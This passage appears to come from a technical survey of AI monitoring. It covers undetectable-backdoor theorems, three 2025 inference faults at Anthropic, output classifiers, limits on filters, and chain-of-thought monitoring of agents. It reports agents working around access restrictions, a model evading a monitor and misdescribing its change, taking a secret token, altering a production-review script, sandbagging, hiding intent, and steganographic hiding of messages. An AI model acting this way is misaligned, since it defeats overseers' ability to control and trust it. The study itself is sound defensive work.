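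| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Any neural network that the developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse), and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation |

The 2024 backdoor is also non-replicable, which means someone who has seen many altered inputs still can't make a new one. The 2022 black-box backdoor has this property too, but the white-box one for random Fourier features does not.

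Language models needed a separate argument because words, unlike numbers, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Kalavasis and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to language models by assuming a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

### What follows for an operator

If these assumptions hold, no efficient inspection can catch every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk that it contains one. The black-box theorem is a strong reason not to rely on test prompts alone. The white-box theorems are less relevant to the language models people download today, because none covers a large model released as unobfuscated weights. A buyer can also refuse an obfuscated model.

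The theorems also don't show that a backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data usually won't meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical tests can pick them up. The results from WeightWatch and the layer-by-layer monitor suggest that ordinary backdoors can be detected.

The theorems also do not rule out that a backdoor leaves a trace while it is active. Their definitions give the inspector the model but not an input that triggers the backdoor, whereas a runtime monitor receives such an input as soon as the attacker uses one. In the black-box case, an operator with a trusted copy of the original classifier could run both models on that input and see their answers differ. Usually the operator has no trusted copy, so the monitor has to find the trace in the activations. Whether a skilled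 attacker could also remove the trace from the activations is an open question, and an obfuscated network's activations might well contain nothing a monitor could use.

The experiments can't settle this, because they used fairly crude backdoors in models with at most 14 billion parameters. The planted behaviours in the trigger tests were insults, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. Neither detector has been tested on a backdoor that occasionally inserts a subtle flaw into otherwise good code, which might require a much smaller change in the model's internal processing.

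Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't depend on detection. Training the finished model further is unreliable, because they show that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's alterations are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. A contractor could also prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that the customer supplied. This would rule out the white-box attacks of 2022, but such proofs take far more computation than the training. They also require the customer to specify the whole training procedure, which a customer who hires a contractor for its expertise usually can't do.

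## What outputs reveal about faults and harmful content

A backdoor, a memory fault or a software bug harms users only once it changes what the model writes or does. An operator who monitors outputs can therefore notice that answers have got worse without knowing why. But a fault can spoil thousands of answers a day while barely changing the average quality of all answers.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

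Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this happening to Claude in August and early September 2025, when three bugs overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs.

| Fault | What went wrong | What users saw | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | Worse answers, often several in a row | Began August 5, fix deployed from September 4 |
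| Output corruption | A wrong setting on TPU servers gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | A fast method of finding the likeliest tokens sometimes lost the top one | Answers that were fine on one request and poor on the next | Began August 25 or 26, rolled back on September 4 for one model and September 12 for another |

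The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. The errors were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others had none.

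The compiler bug had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and could rank different tokens highest. They added a workaround. In August they rewrote the sampling code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in the method for finding the top tokens, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

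User complaints prompted the investigation. They began in early August but looked like normal variation in feedback until late in the month. Anthropic first saw the compiler bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, then recognised its symptoms in user reports about Opus 3. Engineers reduced the bug to a short program that gave correct results on a CPU and wrong ones on a TPU. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic says less about how it traced the other two faults, though it admits it didn't immediately connect a surge of complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change.

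Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, making the bugs harder to reproduce. Anthropic later developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production servers. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and replaced the fast method of finding top tokens with an exact one.

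### When the computation is correct and the answers still get worse

Users complained again in March 2026, and this time the inference servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
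- On March 26, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for more than an hour began clearing it on every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages. Together with other prompt changes it made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Checks on the computation would have found none of these. When the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, the model correctly processed an incomplete request, so a trusted copy given the same request would have produced the same tokens. A signed system prompt wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic made the change deliberately.

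Anthropic's product tests also missed the problems. The bug that deleted reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Each deletion changed the start of the next request, so the server couldn't reuse its cached data. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some customers ran through their usage limits faster than expected. An operator who tracked cache misses per session might have noticed the bug before finding its cause.

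The system prompt change had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and plans slower rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

### Why an average hides a rare fault

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault that affects 1% of requests cuts this to 40%. The overall accuracy becomes

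0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 79.6%,

a drop of 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of a test, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With 1,000 questions it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, three times the drop. To detect the fault 90% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an operator would need about 86,000 questions, even if the normal accuracy were known exactly.

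A smaller test may miss the fault. The chance that 100 independent requests all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With sticky routing, a tester who sends all 100 in one session may reach only one server, which would raise the chance of missing the fault to 99%. Chauvin and colleagues send log-probability requests once an hour, so they would hit the fault about once every four days.

At the peak of the routing error, when 16% of requests were affected, the same loss of accuracy would have lowered the average by 6.4 points, or about five standard errors, which would have been easy to see. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problem, so either the misrouted answers were less damaged than in this example or the tests didn't pass through the production router. Anthropic's decision to test on production servers suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

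### Finding a rare fault sooner

Testing a model on the same questions before and after a change removes much of the noise. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right before an update and 770 after. If the two tests used different questions, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If they used the same questions, the operator can look only at those where the result changed. Suppose 65 went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If the update had done no harm, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and 65 or more of the 100 would go from right to wrong only 0.2% of the time.

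*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test to make this comparison for language models. The test detected a drop of 0.79 points in Llama 3.1 8B with a quantised cache (p = 0.000017), and the researchers report that drops of 0.3 points can be significant. They advise leaving out questions whose result is unlikely to change, since these add computation but no evidence. This let them cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions.

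Pairing the questions doesn't remove the dilution. If 10% of results change by chance between two healthy runs, detecting the 0.4-point drop still takes about 54,000 questions per run. The operator can detect the fault more easily by choosing prompts that a healthy model almost never gets wrong, or by testing each server separately. The table assumes that the fault affects one of 100 equally busy servers and halves that server's accuracy on both easy and ordinary questions.

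| Test | Requests | Chance of detecting the fault | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions sent through the router | 86,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Easy prompts, with 0.1% normally wrong, sent through the router | 2,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Forty ordinary questions sent to each server | 4,000 | 99% | about 10% across all servers |

The easy prompts make the fault easier to detect because so few answers are normally wrong. In 2,000 requests, the operator expects two wrong answers without the fault and twelve with it, so six or more is a good alarm threshold. But a real fault may cause few errors on easy prompts, so an operator has to look for prompts that are stable on healthy servers and fail on broken ones, for example by saving those that exposed earlier bugs.

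Testing each server separately works because the faulty server's score isn't averaged with those of 99 healthy ones. The normal score is 32 out of 40, and the faulty server would average 16, so the operator can flag any server that scores 23 or less. The test also needs to run under realistic traffic, because the compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and an idle server might have passed. A test sent straight to a server bypasses the router, so it would miss routing errors. It would be simpler to detect those by logging which group of servers handled each request and counting the requests that went to the wrong group, which doesn't require judging the answers.

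Some symptoms are specific enough to count across all traffic. If one in 100,000 English answers normally contains a stray Thai or Chinese character, a service that gives a million English answers a day produces ten cases a day. A fault that adds these characters to 0.01% of answers would produce another hundred. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests similar checks for structured output, such as watching for text that other programs can't parse. But the operator must have thought of the symptom beforehand, and the routing error produced no symptom this obvious.

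User reports can cover symptoms nobody anticipated, but their total can hide a fault, just as average accuracy can. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and users normally complain about one answer in 1,000. If a server handling 10,000 of those requests develops a fault and users complain about one in 100 of its answers, total complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,090, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Complaints about that server rise from 10 to 100. An operator who stores the server, software version and time with each complaint can see that increase without reading anyone's conversation.

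### Classifying the answer

Checks for faults compare answers with correct or usual ones, while checks for harmful content assess what an answer would help someone do. The output is the most direct evidence of harm contained in the text, because a prompt filter can only predict what the model will write, and an activation probe detects something that correlated with harm in its training data. A classifier can detect plain instructions for making a weapon in an answer even if the request was disguised to look innocent.

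An operator can hold each answer back until a classifier has scored all of it, or score the answer as it streams. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on inference chips that reviews how companies screen their traffic, Anthropic's output classifier scores each token and halts the answer once the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI has used a fast classifier to pick out its GPT-5 reasoning models' answers on biological topics, and then a reasoning model to determine whether users may see them.

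*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an openly available output classifier, points out that streaming allows two more kinds of error. The classifier may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one too late. If the dangerous detail begins at token 250 and the score crosses the threshold at token 300, the user has already seen 50 tokens of it. Holding back the latest 50 tokens would prevent this, but would delay the output by one second if the model writes 50 tokens a second.

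Test results can also overstate how well such a classifier works. In most collections of harmful answers, nearly every answer is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well using the prompt alone. A tester can check whether it uses the answer by pairing harmful prompts with refusals, and harmless prompts with answers that turn harmful halfway.

The prompt is still useful as context, because "about 40 grams" could belong to a cake recipe or to instructions for a bomb. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Running it on all of Claude's traffic would take about forty times as much computation as their final system, in which a probe that needs little computation selects the conversations the classifier reads.

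### What the text leaves out

Some harm depends on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Running a program that scans a network for weaknesses is routine for the network's owner but may be a crime for anyone else. An accusation is defamatory only if it is false. The harm categories in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reflect this difficulty by allowing very few exceptions for weapons of mass destruction, but treating hate speech and support for people who may harm themselves as dependent on context, with a high risk of false alarms.

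Harm can also depend on what happens later. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. Each sentence of the plan might pass a classifier, and the discrimination might show only in the company's records.

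The output also does not establish intent or cause. In autumn 2026, the head of Keeper, a matchmaking company, accused Claude of sabotage. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change, co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5, that made the matching system disregard members' stated preferences about skin tone. An Anthropic employee replied that some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has set for itself during a long task. The code shows what changed, but it fits either account. An investigator would need the instructions Claude received and a record of its reasoning and actions to choose between them.

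### Harmful outputs that no fast filter can recognise

A filter may not be able to recognise every harmful output, even if it has access to the whole text and unlimited training examples. Ball and colleagues prove this for an artificial case that uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

In one such puzzle, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and trillions of squarings, the shortcut still takes moments,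 while anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another.

The theorem shows that any model whose output is varied enough could be altered to hide an encrypted harmful message in its choice of words, with the answer to a time-lock puzzle as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the encrypted message looks like the random numbers a sampler uses, so the altered model's text is indistinguishable from the original's. A filter can't block this text without also blocking harmless text.

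The guarantee holds against every filter that runs for less than 2^(ελ) steps, where λ sets the size of the puzzle and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Doubling λ squares this limit, while the altered model's running time grows only as a fixed power of λ. The filter can therefore run for much longer than the model and still fail.

The result rests on some strong assumptions. One is that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without the secret primes, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. Another is that a text's harmfulness depends on the message hidden in it, as decided by an imaginary judge that can solve the puzzle and that neither the model nor the filter may consult. Ball and colleagues interpret this judge as the world reacting to the text. It is hard to think of a natural process that would react this way, but an accomplice could. The researchers note that the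 puzzle can be made easier, but the theorem then covers only filters that run correspondingly faster. A recipient willing to compute for a week could then read a message that a filter limited to one second could not.

The theorem also assumes that the filter sees only the prompt and the answer. An operator who runs the seeded check with a trusted copy of the original model has more evidence, because the hidden message replaces the agreed random numbers. The check wouldn't help if the operator had only the altered model.

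Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They argue that weaknesses that seemed contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything. But the theorem shows only that a model with undetectable harmful outputs could exist. It gives no reason to think that ordinary harmful answers, such as readable instructions for a weapon, are hard to recognise, and it doesn't estimate how many a real classifier misses.

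### Rules that no monitor can enforce exactly

Other limits apply however much time the monitor has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a monitor that sees each action a program is about to take and can stop the program before it acts. The rule it must enforce is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. For example, the rule might forbid sending an email after reading the payroll file but allow the same two actions in the opposite order. Any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden.

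A monitor is exact if it stops every forbidden sequence before the step that would complete it and never stops a permitted one. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given sequence is forbidden. Such an algorithm can serve as the monitor by checking the sequence that each proposed action would create. Conversely, an exact monitor provides such an algorithm, because we can feed it any sequence step by step and see whether it stops the sequence.

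Many rules about meaning or effects are undecidable. Suppose a model writes a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes a file. The program deletes the file only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will end. So no check of the text can catch every program that would delete a file without also flagging some that wouldn't. Monitoring the program as it runs is much easier, because the monitor only has to recognise the delete command and block it.

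| Rule | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Block any text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by searching the text |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block every program that would delete a file if someone ran it | No, unless each program is sure to end within a known number of steps |
| Stop a running program when it tries to delete a file | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |

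The monitor's advantage depends on the condition in the last row. The monitor also loses this advantage if the forbidden action is delivering a text that breaks an undecidable rule, because it must then judge the text before delivery. Still, an operator who can express a rule as a list of forbidden actions should enforce it where the actions take place rather than try to predict them from the text.

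The impossibility result for checks on text assumes that the model can produce a string of any length. Real services limit the length of answers, so the set of possible answers is finite and therefore decidable, since a table could list the verdict on each one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an exact filter for a real service, although nobody could build such a table for answers of 1,000 tokens.

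When the theorem applies, every filter for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many texts, but people may never write any of them. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and makes wrongly blocking permitted ones as rare as desired, although they give no general way to find it. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for ordinary traffic.

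A low average error rate does not protect against people who search for the errors. If attackers send 100 of a service's one million daily requests and 5% of those get a harmful answer past the filter, the filter's miss rate over all traffic is only 0.0005%, but the attackers still get five harmful answers a day. Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a particular pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain kind of content.

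## Reading an agent's reasoning and actions

An agent may run hundreds of commands before it gives a final answer, and most of the harm it can do happens before that answer. An operator can have a second language model, the monitor, read the agent's instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and their results. The monitor gets a description of the conduct to look for and returns a verdict, usually with a category and a severity. People then review the serious cases.

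### What each record adds

Suppose a company's agent is repairing a program and tries to send a customer file to an outside server.

| Record | What it contains | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A note that the upload filter is blocking the file, and a plan to try another route | Why the agent did it |
| Tool call | A command to send the file to the outside server | What the agent attempted |
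| Tool result | "Connection timed out" | What the agent knew afterwards |
| Network log | 40 MB sent to that server before the connection dropped | What took effect |

A monitor couldn't tell from the tool call alone whether the agent knew the upload was forbidden. It might mistakenly conclude from the tool result that nothing had left the company. The network log corrects that mistake, provided the agent can't edit the log, so the operator should keep it on a machine the agent can't reach.

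OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission to act, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone don't show whether it mistook those messages for approval, but in some runs it identified them as automated in its reasoning.

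In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing ordinary coding work. In one run, Astra redirected a request to a server outside the monitoring system and presented the change as a permitted test. A monitor with the full transcript let the change pass. The researchers knew the sabotage had worked because they checked the recorded state of the services. An operator could similarly compare the servers that receive requests with a list of approved servers.

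### Why punishing bad reasoning backfires

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that a monitor reading the chain of thought had caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. Penalising such reasoning during training didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and it taught the models to hide their intent.

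Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. On a problem that the model can honestly solve one time in ten, honest work earns 0.1 points on average and cheating with a written plan earns 0. Cheating without writing the plan down earns 1, so training favours it. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has to avoid penalising the model during training for what the monitor finds there.

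### Comparing what monitors can read

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compared monitors that read only the reasoning with monitors that read only the actions and final answers. The comparison used 13 evaluations with 24 environments in all, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
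- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask whether the model did something that the researchers can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor passes. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and passes 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

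Reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading the actions alone in almost every setting, and longer reasoning made the models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Monitorability was very low in a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

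Intervention tests are hard to score because a model may give the same answer without the intervention. If a hint raises the share of a certain answer from 20% to 60%, a third of those answers would have occurred anyway, and the monitor shouldn't attribute them to the hint. Even if the hint has no effect, chance will make it seem to have one on roughly half the questions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that this problem had produced a misleading result at OpenAI. Monitorability on a sandbagging test had appeared to fall late in a training run, but the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and the test was scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor.

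### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use, which can sometimes read the code behind the company's safeguards and try to change it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) relays the company's March 2026 account. According to that account, the monitor was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full conversation, including reasoning and tool results, within 30 minutes after a session ended. It covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

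In five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. Overall, OpenAI found that agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried several workarounds and disguised what it was doing by splitting the work into steps that each looked harmless. It then settled on a permitted approach. The instructions from OpenAI's developers had encouraged this behavior, and rewording them made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

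The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and others that they hadn't. This is limited evidence that it misses little. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor caught all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Employees also report only what they notice, so their reports are little help in judging how well the monitor catches misconduct that is hard to see. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed on real traffic. An agent can also copy a file in a second, so a review half an hour after the session can only limit the damage.

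Later examples suggest that a monitor can detect much of this conduct without reading the agent's reasoning. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and published four of the more serious cases. In one, the user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra altered a script that allowed only reviewed code into production. A monitor could recognise either case from the user's request and the tool calls.

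### How far a model can shape its reasoning

An agent's reasoning is poor evidence if the agent can freely control what it writes there. In March 2026, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, working with OpenAI, measured this ability, which they call controllability, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. They built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing standard benchmark problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

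The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper's conference version, gives the example of a genetics problem that the model had to reason about without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that kind 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* adds that models often stated in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning reduced control, as did reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. One open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during this stage. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

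Older Claude models scored higher than newer ones. One of the researchers hypothesizes that the older models' training may have put pressure on their reasoning text.

Writing in lowercase is different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test may over- or underestimate a model's ability to hide one. It describes the test as an early warning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, warned that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives figures from the system card, with the AI Security Institute's measurements in the second and third rows.

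| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The institute's own test of the same ability | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers caught by a monitor reading only the reasoning, when the model had orders to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

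The institute warns that Astra may have met some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9 minutes.

When nobody asked Astra to hide anything, the main change was that its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty. At equal length, most of the gap disappeared, except in two sets of tests. For example, information added to the prompt changed Astra's answers to some health questions, but its reasoning never mentioned that information and gave a justification that appeared independent of it. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was clumsier at hiding what it did. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them less well. Monitors that read the full transcript generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

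Astra also behaved differently when told it was being monitored. OpenAI ordered it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a notice that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions still caught every successful attack.

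In a harder test, Astra had to solve a long maths problem secretly during a coding job. The full-transcript monitor detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide lengthy reasoning in innocent text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, objects that notes can help with a forbidden task without revealing it, just as someone planning a crime can write down train times without exposing the plan. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because the working was plainly out of place in a coding job and the monitor was instructed to look for irrelevant maths.

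Astra's lower monitorability could also account for some of its apparent improvement over Sol. In the 54,218 repeated tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags and Sol 73. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misconduct but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. Catch rates are unlikely to differ that much for misconduct that shows in the tool calls, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

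### The dispute over recurrent depth

In a conventional model, each token passes through the layers once. If a chain of dependent steps is too long for one pass, the model has to write tokens to continue it, which is a good reason to expect hard reasoning to leave some text. Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping, which sends activations through some layers again before the model writes the next token. As a simplified example, if each layer does one step, a model with 100 layers needs at least ten tokens to do 1,000 dependent steps. If it runs all its layers twice per token, it needs only five.

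The technique makes models cheaper to run for a given ability. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra, which still writes a chain of thought, than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called using the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face.

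OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he said Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI hasn't found the cause of the rise in controllability, but it is "quite confident" that the architecture wasn't responsible and fairly confident that training didn't directly grade the reasoning to any significant degree. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern in the March study. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for greater capability alone to explain, and lists the looping as a possible cause.

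The argument intensified around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI reports that Korbak believes he was fired for warning about the loss of monitorability. In an open letter, the three argued that companies which rely on monitorability for safety shouldn't pursue developments that reduce it further. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The public statements don't show which account is true.

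They also don't settle what looping does to monitorability. In September Korbak had attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture, so his case for restraint doesn't depend on looping having caused it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence from a much smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. As the number of loops increased, monitors that read only the final answer declined more on some tasks than monitors that read the reasoning. In selected examples, the reasoning still explained how the answer depended on a cue in the prompt, but the answer no longer did. The paper doesn't treat this as deliberate concealment, and a model that small is a poor guide to Astra. A better test would compare two large models that differ only in looping.

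### Which claims depend on the reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part has to appear in a form the monitor can read.

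| Claim about an agent | Evidence that can support it | Does it depend on the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| It tried to read a forbidden file | The tool call and the access rules | No |
| The file left the company | Network and system records | No |
| It knew that the action was forbidden | The reasoning, or a clear refusal it had received earlier | Often |
| It failed a test on purpose | The reasoning, or much better results on similar tasks | Largely |
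| It has no hidden aim | The absence of any such aim in the reasoning | Yes |

A written plan that matches the actions that follow is strong evidence of purpose, even if the reasoning omits a lot. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence of a lack of purpose, and Astra's empty chains of thought weaken it further. Deception probes might help with the last three claims, but using them to establish what a model believes is also difficult.

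Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is the hardest behavior to detect from action records, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor read the full transcript and caught almost none of this sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

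Customers who run agents on someone else's model have to rely on action records even more. The ordinary interface gave the AI Security Institute summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long hacking exercises. The customer's own systems still record which commands the agent ran and where the data went.

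## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

The operator has to decide which of a monitor's scores or verdicts should raise an alarm. The right choice depends partly on how common misconduct is. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are bad. A probe with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the bad exchanges and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

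The share of alarms that are genuine is the monitor's precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are bad), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. In a laboratory test where half the exchanges are bad, the same probe would have a precision of 99%. On the live service its precision is 0.9%, because harmless exchanges outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to one.

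### Sending flagged cases to a second monitor

Few companies could have people read 10,000 alarms a day. A cheaper option is a cascade, which passes the flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate monitor, such as a language model that reads the whole exchange. If this second monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the probe's, people would have about 86 bad exchanges and 100 harmless ones to check each day.

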